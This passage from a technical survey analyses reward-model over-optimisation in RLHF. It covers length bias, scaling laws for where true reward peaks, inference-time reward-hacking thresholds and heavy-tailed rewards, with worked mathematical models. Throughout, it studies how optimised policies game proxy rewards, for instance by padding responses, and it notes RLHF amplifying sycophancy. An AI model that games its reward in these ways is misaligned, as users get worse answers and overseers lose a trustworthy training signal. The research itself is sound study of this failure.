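A request for a detailed explanation deserves a longer answer than a request for a date. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built this idea into a reward model. Their model produces a quality score, a length score and a weight w(x) that depends only on the prompt, then combines them:

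reward = quality score + w(x) · length score.

They compared the model with the adjustable weight against people's preferences on questions from four Reddit forums, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation between people's ratings and answer length varied from forum to forum. An ordinary reward model relied heavily on length in all four, while the adjustable model followed the human pattern more closely.

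On the WebGPT comparisons, the adjustable model agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time, and an ordinary reward model did so 62.2% of the time. Two methods that tried to remove the influence of length altogether reached only 59.1% and 57.9%. The adjustable model lost its small advantage over the ordinary one when Bu and colleagues started from other language models. With LLaMA-3-8B, for example, it agreed with people 63.3% of the time, and the ordinary model 64.5%.

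They also report results separately for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" questions, but they label a pair length-sensitive if people chose the longer answer and length-neutral if people chose the shorter one. A short answer may win because it is correct and the long one is wrong, and that doesn't show how much length the question deserves. The forum comparison is better evidence that the value of length depends on the question, because it groups the data by topic and not by which answer won.

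If questions differ in this way, pooling them can produce a bend without any length bias. Suppose half the questions need 50 tokens and half need 300, each token adds equally to quality until the answer is complete, and the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds at every length. An unbiased judge's average score then rises steadily up to 50 tokens, half as fast from 50 to 300, and not at all after that. The first bend reflects the share of questions with short answers. The bend at 100 tokens could arise similarly, since the data come from everyday dialogue, in which many questions need only a brief reply.

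### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure the bias curve itself, researchers would need to pad the same answers by increasing amounts and score them at each length. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) runs a similar test on a metric for how much a dialogue response contributes, adding increasing amounts of irrelevant text, redundant text, or new text relevant to the question. Irrelevant and redundant text changed the metric only slightly, while new relevant text raised it much more. No published study appears to have run such a test on a reward model to trace its length bias.

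For a reward model, the experiment could start with complete answers of 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens to the same prompts. Researchers would add padding in 50-token steps up to perhaps 1,000 tokens, using repetition in some versions and wordy restatement in others. For an answer of length l with k tokens of padding, the change in score is

b(l + k) − b(l) + the change in quality.

Padding usually makes an answer a little worse, so people would also have to rate the padded versions to estimate the last term. Comparing each answer only with its own padded versions would remove differences between prompts. Setting the generation limit well above 1,000 tokens would avoid unfinished answers.

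Once researchers have allowed for the loss of quality, a linear length bias would add the same amount to the score with each step of padding, while a saturating one would add less each time. The different starting lengths matter because the judge might also respond to the repetition itself. If the gains fade at the same total length whatever the starting length, the plateau comes from how the judge scores length. If they fade after the same amount of padding, the judge is probably reacting to the repetition. If they never fade, even though the ordinary curve of score against length is flat, the plateau comes from the responses.

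## Where does true reward peak as optimisation increases?

A length bias does little harm until someone optimises against the reward model, so the harm depends on how much optimisation it takes before true reward starts to fall. Researchers have measured this for whole reward models, without separating length bias from other errors, and have fitted formulas to the results.

### An experiment with an artificial gold standard

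Tracking true reward during optimisation takes a huge number of quality judgements, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions with this model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000.

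They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled them to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 is a gain of one standard deviation.

A formula chosen to fit best-of-n results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, also predicted the results well when the experiment was extended to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, and their KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

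In both cases, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. This smooth pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For example, one prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

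### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α describes the gain from optimisation and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. Their values depend on the method and the proxy.

R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these values into the formulas gives the rest of the table.

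| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak value | about 7.4 times the peak value |

(In one caption, Gao and colleagues give α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this is the peak's location and not its height.)

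The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to β than the best-of-n peak. In an invented example with α at 1 in both formulas, best-of-n with β at 0.25 peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Reducing β by a quarter moves the peak to 7.1 nats, or about 3,300 samples. For reinforcement learning with β at 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, and reducing β by a quarter moves it to 106. A small error in estimating β can therefore put the predicted peak for reinforcement learning far from the actual one.

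Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from a theory of why reward models fail. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) removes this problem, but Gao and colleagues found that it made predictions substantially worse at higher KL divergence. They also failed to find a good formula for proxy reward, which grows roughly in proportion to d but bends slightly.

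The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy reward for the same early gain in gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies have a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fits proxies of every size, so the smaller β alone makes true reward peak later and higher for larger proxies. For best-of-n, both α and β change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

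Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less over-optimisation. Using four times as much data improved gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference to it. α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

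Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that the peak's location depends mainly on the proxy, although Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, much as stopping training early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

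They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy during optimisation. Suppose developers do this k times, dividing the total distance d into k equal stages. If α and β stay the same at each stage and the distances add up, gold reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With k rounds, gold reward peaks at k times the d of a single round, or k² times the KL divergence, and the peak is k times as high. Three rounds would therefore allow nine times the KL divergence before gold reward fell. This result is calculated, not measured, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

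### The same pattern without a separate reward model

True quality can peak and then decline under DPO, even though DPO has no separate proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same comparisons. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. Their stand-in for true reward was the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

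For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With looser constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergence under the same constraints and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. In these methods, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger model improves both. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that policy size alone hardly moves the peak.

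Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula. The experiment thus confirms that there is a peak and that d is a convenient scale, but it doesn't show which of the two formulas is more accurate. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so it is also unclear how much the peak would vary between runs.

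### When true reward has only one peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies whether quality can recover after it starts to fall, for methods that sample several responses and use the proxy to choose among them. Its "hacking threshold" is the over-optimisation point expressed as a setting of the sampling method, which for best-of-n is the number of samples.

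Their analysis uses each response's rank u in proxy reward, as in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n. Let r(u) be the true reward of the response at rank u. The expected true reward is the average of r(u) over the winner's possible ranks:

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The hacking threshold is a value of n at which f stops rising.

Khalaf and colleagues claim that f has at most one turning point if true reward is bounded and the sampling method meets two conditions. First, a stronger setting must shift probability towards higher ranks. Second, a small increase in the setting must raise the probability of higher ranks by a larger percentage than that of lower ranks. Best-of-n meets both conditions.

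Expected true reward can have more than one turning point as the number of samples increases. Suppose a proxy ranks the responses and the highest-ranked sample is chosen. The lowest-ranked half of responses are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are worthless, and the top 0.1% are good. If a good response has a true reward of 1 and a worthless one has 0, expected true reward is 0.40 with one sample and 0.61 with three. It falls to 0.05 with 45 samples, then rises to 0.63 with 1,000.

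An extra condition repairs the result for best-of-n. If r is smooth, integrating by parts and then differentiating gives

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) · uⁿ · ln(1/u) du.

The factor uⁿ · ln(1/u) is positive, and as n grows it puts relatively more weight on high ranks. If quality r, followed from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top, rises to a single turning point and then falls, f′ can change from positive to negative only once, so f has at most one peak.

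With at most one turning point, four shapes are possible:

- True reward rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which is the usual case of reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".
- It falls from the start, so the best policy is the reference policy.

They predict the shape of the true-reward curve from whether quality rises or falls at each end of the ranking. The top end determines how true reward changes when n is very large. The bottom end is a less reliable guide to small n, because with one sample every rank already counts equally. If quality peaks near the bottom of the ranking, for example, true reward can fall as soon as a second sample is added.

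True reward can rise throughout optimisation even if the proxy gets every score wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its proxy reward. For a given n, true reward stops rising with λ when true and proxy reward have zero covariance among the selected responses. The same condition holds for the KL-regularised optimum, with the multiplier 1/β from the KL penalty in place of λ. In both cases, increasing the multiplier raises true reward while responses with higher proxy reward are still better on average, and lowers it once they are worse.

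In the three-answer example from the beginning, the covariance between true and proxy reward is 0.78 at a multiplier of 0.5, 0.01 at 1, and −0.20 at 2. True reward therefore peaks at a multiplier just above 1.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy wrong only for the 5% with the highest scores, where true reward fell as proxy reward rose. From about 50 samples onwards, soft best-of-n with the best value of λ gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. This is expected because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the faulty 5%, and ordinary best-of-n will then choose one of them.

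The algorithm needs true reward scores for a set of sample responses to find the best setting. The paper suggests getting these scores from a stronger reward model or a language model judge. If that judge also favours long answers, the estimated threshold may fall past the point where true reward peaks.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The earlier formulas leave open how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer an answer. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

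√min(log M, K).

The derivation starts from a simplified model in which the true rewards of all possible responses are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Two limits apply to any policy that learns from the comparisons.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. Raising the average of a normally distributed reward by s standard deviations costs at least s²/2 nats, so K nats can buy a gain of at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about the rest. On average only 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N). Together, the limits give

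gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can achieve a gain of the same order. They therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Because of the logarithm, the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%, from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The KL budget at which the two limits meet rises from 7.6 to 14.5 nats.

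This law gives an upper bound on true reward and doesn't predict a decline. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy is the best estimate of true reward that the data allow, so true reward levels off as the KL budget grows. The declines in the experiments must come from proxies that are worse estimates than this one.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold reward model experiment with newer and larger models. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, supplied the labels. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A separate Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. This gave 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in total.

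The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples each, or about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n and fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to these peaks.

The curves fit closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) of 99% for the two smaller proxies and 97% for the largest. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, R² for the two smaller proxies was still about 95% to 96%. Replacing best-of-n with an approximation of the KL-regularised optimum made little difference.

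These figures are weaker evidence for the square root than they seem. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in ln M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the predicted curve. With noisy labels, the curve without the square root did slightly better. Over this range of data, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly a straight line in ln M. The tests with the two larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels were noise-free. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

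The fit also covers only the height of the peak, not its location, so the recommendation to increase the KL budget with log(pM) rests on the theory. The researchers added comparisons by adding new prompts, so part of the improvement may come from greater variety. They didn't train any policies against the proxies, and they leave both policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Length is not a variable in any of these laws

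Gao and colleagues' curves depend on KL divergence and two fitted coefficients. Aouad and colleagues' law depends on KL divergence and the number of comparisons. The hacking threshold depends on how true reward changes with the proxy's ranking. Length can affect all of these, but none of the formulas includes it.

Gao and colleagues use length to explain why true reward might fall. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Optimisation then makes responses so long that extra length no longer improves them. The researchers think failures of this kind, outside the range of the training data, account for most of β. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, but they did not measure how much of β came from length in this experiment.

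Rafailov and colleagues tested, separately from their fitted curve, how well a linear function of length predicts the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, which acts as the reward in DPO. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. The smallest models also over-optimised soonest, so length may have contributed, but other weaknesses of small models could also explain the early over-optimisation.

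The best-of-n formula can be derived from assumptions about length, but other kinds of error could produce the same curve, so a good fit doesn't show that those assumptions hold. If a reward model's length bias changed from linear to saturating, researchers could fit new values of α and β to the results, but they couldn't have calculated those values in advance from the shape of the bias.

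## How does the shape of the length bias move the peak?

In simple models, true reward peaks later with a length bias that levels off than with a linear one, and it can have no peak at all. Levelling off protects much less against over-optimisation if it happens far beyond the best length, or if the reward model has other faults. The worked models are invented for illustration, and their numbers are calculated rather than measured.

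### The covariance condition

Let λ stand for the multiplier 1/β, so that the KL-regularised optimum weights each response by exp(λ · proxy). If E₀ is an average over the reference policy and E_λ an average over the optimised policy, then

E_λ[true] = E₀[true · exp(λ · proxy)] / E₀[exp(λ · proxy)].

Differentiating this ratio with respect to λ gives

dE_λ[true]/dλ = E_λ[true · proxy] − E_λ[true] · E_λ[proxy] = Cov_λ(true, proxy).

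A peak therefore requires this covariance to reach zero, as it did in the three-answer example. By the same calculation, proxy reward changes with λ at a rate equal to its variance, which is never negative, so proxy reward never falls as λ increases. KL divergence grows at λ times that variance, a special case of a formula that Khalaf and colleagues derive. The peak is therefore at the same policy whether we measure pressure by λ or by KL divergence. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same identity to a fixed policy as its mix of inputs shifts. In that setting too, the proxy can improve while true value stalls or falls.

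If the proxy is a quality score plus a length bias b, the covariance has two parts:

Cov_λ(true, proxy) = Cov_λ(true, quality score) + Cov_λ(true, b).

Under a saturating bias, b is almost constant once most responses are long enough to reach the plateau. The second part is then close to zero, and length has little further effect on true reward. Under a linear bias, b keeps varying with length, so the second part can keep falling until it outweighs the first.

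The covariance has to be recalculated as the policy changes, and its value at the start can mislead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how far optimisation shifts any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a user's false belief:

change in g = Cov₀(g, exp(λ · proxy)) / E₀[exp(λ · proxy)].

For best-of-n, the change is n · Cov₀(g, uⁿ⁻¹), where u is the response's rank in proxy reward. Under weak pressure, the first formula reduces to λ · Cov₀(g, proxy), so the sign of the ordinary correlation between g and the proxy gives the direction of the change. Under strong pressure, the exponential puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring responses, so a few extreme ones can reverse that direction.

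Suppose a model's short answers all score 1, while 99% of its long answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Long answers have the lower average, so weak optimisation makes them rarer. Once λ passes about 0.4, the few that score 10 have enough weight to make long answers more common than under the reference policy. If the best long answers scored only 2, this would not happen until λ reached 4.6. A ceiling on the bonus for length can therefore matter a great deal even if it affects very few of the reference policy's responses.

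### A peak from a linear bias

Let q be the part of a response's quality that has nothing to do with length, and let z be its length in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. If responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, then z = 1 means 250 tokens. Under the reference policy, q and z are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. True reward and proxy reward are

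true = q + 0.5z − 0.25z²,

proxy = q + z.

Extra length is useful up to z = 1 and harmful beyond that, but the reward model gives the same credit for every token.

Multiplying a standard normal distribution by exp(λz) and rescaling it moves its mean to λ and leaves its variance at 1. Optimisation therefore moves the means of both q and z to λ. Since the mean of z² is then λ² + 1, mean true reward is 1.5λ − 0.25(λ² + 1). Subtracting its starting value of −0.25 leaves

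gain = 1.5λ − 0.25λ².

Each of the two shifts adds λ²/2 nats, so the KL divergence is λ². The covariance is 1.5 − 0.5λ, which reaches zero at λ = 3. True reward peaks there, with a gain of 2.25 at 9 nats, and returns to its starting value by λ = 6.

At the peak, responses average 350 tokens, 100 more than the best length of 250. True reward keeps rising past the best length because quality is still improving, and it starts to fall only when the extra length lowers it faster than better quality raises it. A developer who stopped optimising as soon as responses passed 250 tokens would stop too early.

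Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues do, turns the gain into

gain = d(1.5 − 0.25d).

This is their best-of-n formula with α = 1.5 and β = 0.25. The same form follows whenever the features are normally distributed, the proxy is a weighted sum of them and true reward is quadratic. A linear length bias is thus one possible source of the curve. However, the model describes an ideal form of reinforcement learning, and they fitted a different formula for reinforcement learning.

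### How a plateau removes it

Suppose the reward model stops giving credit for length at 250 tokens, so the proxy is q + min(z, 1), while true reward is unchanged. The proxy then bends exactly at the best length.

| λ | KL, linear | Gain, linear | KL, saturating | Gain, saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 2.25 | 5.4 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 36.0 | 0.00 | 19.3 | 6.40 |

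With the saturating bias, there is no longer a peak. Quality still improves by λ, as with the linear bias, but length increases only by a limited amount. The mean of z equals λ times the share of responses below the bend, and that share shrinks as λ grows. At λ = 3, the share is 39%, so the mean of z is 1.17, compared with 3 under the linear bias.

However strong the pressure, response lengths can only approach those of the reference responses longer than 250 tokens, which make up 16% of the total and average 276 tokens. Restricting the policy to these responses requires a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, so the length bonus can never account for more than that. Length's contribution to true reward rises to about 0.41 and then falls towards 0.38, a decline far too small to offset the growth in quality.

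The saturating proxy's advantage comes partly from using KL divergence more efficiently. At λ = 3, it achieves a gain of 3.40 with a divergence of 5.4 nats. At the same divergence, the linear proxy gains 2.14, because half of its divergence goes into making responses longer.

### Where the bend is relative to the best length

A plateau helps only if responses reach it before extra length has greatly reduced the true reward. The next table varies the position of the bend while keeping the same true reward, which peaks at 250 tokens.

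| Length at which the bonus stops | Gain at λ = 3 | Gain at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 3.40 | 6.40 |
| 350 tokens | 2.88 | 5.46 |
| 500 tokens | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Never | 2.25 | 0.00 |

With the bend at 350 tokens, true reward still never falls, although some responses become too long. With the bend at 500, the plateau comes too late to affect the peak, which stays near λ = 3, as it does without a plateau. The plateau does limit the decline afterwards, and true reward recovers after falling to about 1.7.

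A steeper bonus can cause a fall even if the bend is closer. Suppose the reference policy's average of 200 tokens is already the best length, and the reward model gives a large bonus up to 300 tokens:

true = q − 0.5z²,

proxy = q + 3 · min(z, 2).

True reward first peaks early, at λ = 0.16, with a gain of 0.08. The gain falls to 0.06 at λ = 0.25 and −0.35 at λ = 1, then recovers to 0.09 at λ = 2 and keeps rising. Responses lengthen quickly at first, and the harm soon outweighs the early improvement in quality. Once most responses are on the plateau of the length bias, their length hardly changes and further improvement in quality makes up the loss.

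A linear bonus with the same initial slope would peak at λ = 0.11, so the plateau delays the first peak only slightly. But it prevents a much larger loss, since the gain under the linear bonus would be −16 at λ = 2.

The covariance in this example is zero at two points, the peak and the bottom of the dip. Khalaf and colleagues find the best setting by searching numerically for a zero, which works if true reward has a single peak. Here the search could stop at the bottom of the dip. Their single-peak claim assumes a bounded true reward, so it doesn't apply to this model.

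### Why a fitted slope doesn't locate the peak

Researchers often summarise length bias by fitting a straight line to score against length. For the bonus min(z, 1), a line fitted over the reference policy's responses has a slope of 0.84, which equals the share of responses below the bend. A saturating bias must therefore be 1.19 times as steep before the bend as a linear bias with the same fitted slope. If the bend were at the reference average, the saturating bias would have to be twice as steep before it.

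The fitted slope also depends on which responses the researchers use. Lamparth and colleagues stress that this kind of linear measure describes a reward model together with a set of responses, not the reward model alone. For the proxy q + min(z, 1), the slope falls from 0.84 on the reference policy's responses to 0.35 on responses after optimisation at λ = 3, although the reward model hasn't changed.

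A fitted slope can hide a serious difference between two reward models. For example, the proxy q + z keeps rewarding length, while q + 2 · min(z, 5) stops at 450 tokens. Researchers might test both on a wordier model whose responses average 450 tokens, with the same standard deviation of 50. Half of those responses are below the bend, where the saturating bonus has a slope of 2, and half are above it, where the slope is 0. Its fitted slope is therefore 1, the same as the linear bonus's.

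However, with the original true reward and a reference policy that averages 200 tokens, the linear proxy peaks at λ = 3 and 9 nats, with a gain of 2.25. The saturating proxy has twice the slope in the relevant range and first peaks at λ of about 1 and 2.5 nats, with a gain of only 1. Its flattening elsewhere on the curve does not prevent this early peak.

A bend at 100 tokens, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, can therefore help or hurt, depending on how long the reference policy's responses are and how long they should be. The right length is hard to measure. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared the lengths of model responses with those of target answers in several datasets. GPT-3 models mostly wrote one to three times as much as the target, while Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 models often wrote more than ten times as much.

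Those targets are lengths for a sufficient answer, which may be shorter than the answer people like most. In Hu and colleagues' small study, for instance, people usually preferred GPT-4's ordinary answers to its concise ones. If the targets are nevertheless the best length, many reference policies are already too wordy, and any bonus for extra length is harmful from the start.

### Other errors bring the peak back

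The plateau in the second model removes the peak only because the reward model has no flaw other than its length bias. Suppose there is another feature w, independent of both quality and length, such as how confidently a response states its claims. The proxy adds 0.5w, while true reward subtracts 0.25w², so large departures from the usual level of confidence are harmful in either direction.

Optimisation moves the mean of w to 0.5λ. This lowers true reward by 0.0625λ² and costs another 0.125λ² nats. The peak returns for both shapes of length bias:

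| Length bias | λ at the peak | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.4 | 6.5 nats | 1.8 |
| Saturating at 250 tokens | about 8 | about 41 nats | 4.4 |

The plateau still delays the peak considerably. Best-of-n would need more than 10¹⁸ samples to reach 41 nats, so only policy training could reach that point.

The plateau also changes which flaw the optimisation exploits. At any given λ, w moves equally far under both shapes. At a given KL divergence, it moves further under the saturating bias, because less of the divergence goes into length. At 6.5 nats, the mean of w is 1.5 under the saturating bias and 1.2 under the linear one, but true reward still rises more, by 2.8 compared with 1.8. That could reverse if w lowered true reward more strongly, and Lamparth and colleagues did observe a model become overconfident and less accurate when they penalised length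 in training.

### Very long responses

Extreme lengths are very rare under a normal distribution, but the lengths of real responses vary much more. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that, across 1,000 chatbot prompts with 100 responses each, the 99th percentile of length for a prompt was on average 10.8 times the median. In the model with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, the ratio would be 1.6.

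The paper also tested which distributions fit these lengths. A log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of length follows Student's t distribution, passed a standard test of fit for 93% of prompts. A log-normal distribution passed for 60% and an exponential one for 11%. One explanation is that some responses have a very low chance of stopping at any given token, for example while the model is in the middle of a structured data object. If enough responses are like this, the share longer than n tokens shrinks only as a power of n. A hundred responses per prompt are too few to show much about the most extreme lengths, so the evidence for this exact pattern is limited.

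A linear length bias gives the proxy reward the same kind of upper tail as response length. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy is heavy-tailed, E₀[exp(λ · proxy)] is infinite at every positive λ, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies. Some policies can also raise the proxy enormously with almost no KL divergence.

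Suppose the share of responses longer than l tokens is (100/l)² for any l above 100. One response in a million is then longer than 100,000 tokens, and those responses average 200,000. A policy that produces them once in a thousand times raises its average length by about 200 tokens, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If the bonus is one point per 100 tokens, proxy reward rises by two points although 999 responses in every thousand are no better than before. Producing responses of more than 10 million tokens once in 100,000 times gives the same rise with a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats.

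A saturating bias prevents this. If the bonus ranges from 0 to R points, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average bonus by at most R√(K/2) points. When R is 2, a divergence of 0.006 nats can add at most 0.11 points.

In practice, a token limit bounds response length, so even a linear bonus has a maximum. In this example, a limit of 1,000 tokens would cap the bonus at 10 points. Any such maximum removes the catastrophic case, but a high limit can still give rare long responses a large, easily gained advantage.

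*Catastrophic Goodhart* looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found that rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. One test scored random sequences of exactly 1,024 tokens, and another scored Llama-7B-chat responses of at most 133 tokens. These tests provide little evidence about length bias because length was either fixed or confined to a narrow range. A search for unusually high-scoring sequences also found none that could raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

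Light tails aren't enough to prevent over-optimisation either. The paper's guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that true reward is light-tailed and unbounded, and that the error is independent of it. The guarantee can fail without independence. In one of the paper's examples, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has random errors only when true reward is between −1 and 1. These errors average zero, but the highest proxy scores come from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the selected scores get higher, average true reward eventually returns to its starting value.

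The first worked model has the same weakness. Its error, proxy minus true reward, is 0.5z + 0.25z², which is light-tailed but not independent of true reward, since both depend on z. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that this kind of dependence explains the declines Gao and colleagues observed. If so, a saturating length bias helps mainly because it stops pushing responses towards harmful lengths, and secondarily because it protects against extreme tails.

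Developers can also limit the damage by changing the penalty on drift instead of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises making very rare responses much more common more heavily. In the example above, producing the 100,000-token responses a thousand times more often gives a KL divergence of 0.006 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 0.69 nats. The Rényi divergence is also 0.69 nats for the 10-million-token version, so choosing rarer responses no longer lowers the penalty on the exploit. The paper's guarantees cover tails that shrink like exp(−xᶿ) for some positive θ, but the power law in this example has a heavier tail than that.

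An alternative is to bound the whole reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, which uses the Bradley-Terry probability of beating a reference response as the training reward, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. PAR flattens large differences in quality as well as large length bonuses, whereas a plateau in the length bias alone leaves the quality score unchanged. *Catastrophic Goodhart* warns that bounding a reward can distort the goal, for example if a trading agent's reward no longer distinguished a large profit from an enormous one.

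### What the models leave out

Length and quality are independent in these models, but they may be related in real responses. If their correlation is 0.5 in the first model, selecting for quality also selects for length, and the linear proxy peaks at 6 nats instead of 9. With a correlation of −0.5, it peaks at 18 nats. The gain at the peak is 2.25 in every case.

Correlation between quality and length matters more for the saturating proxy, because it brings back a peak that the plateau had removed. With a correlation of 0.5 and the bend at 250 tokens, true reward peaks at λ of about 10 and 50 nats. By then the bonus no longer rewards extra length, but better responses still tend to be longer, and the reward model doesn't penalise the excess. To prevent this, the length score would have to fall beyond the best length.

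The relation between length and quality may also be more complicated than a simple correlation. Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, sampled ten responses to each prompt from 13 open models and found that the text sometimes broke down in only some of the ten. If broken responses tend to be long, the longest responses are worse than a smooth curve suggests, and a linear bias would lower quality sooner.

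A generation limit makes a linear length bias less dangerous because it caps the length of responses. But when a policy pushes its responses towards the limit, some may be cut off before they finish, which can lower quality long before the extra length becomes a problem.

The most doubtful assumption is that the reward model measures q equally well everywhere. At λ = 6, fewer than one in a billion reference responses would match the quality of the average response, and a real reward model has not been trained on anything that good. Real quality also has a ceiling, since a complete and correct answer can hardly become six standard deviations better. The lack of a peak in the second model therefore shows only that length no longer causes one. Errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data can still produce a peak at much lower pressure, as Gao and colleagues suspected of their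 own proxies.

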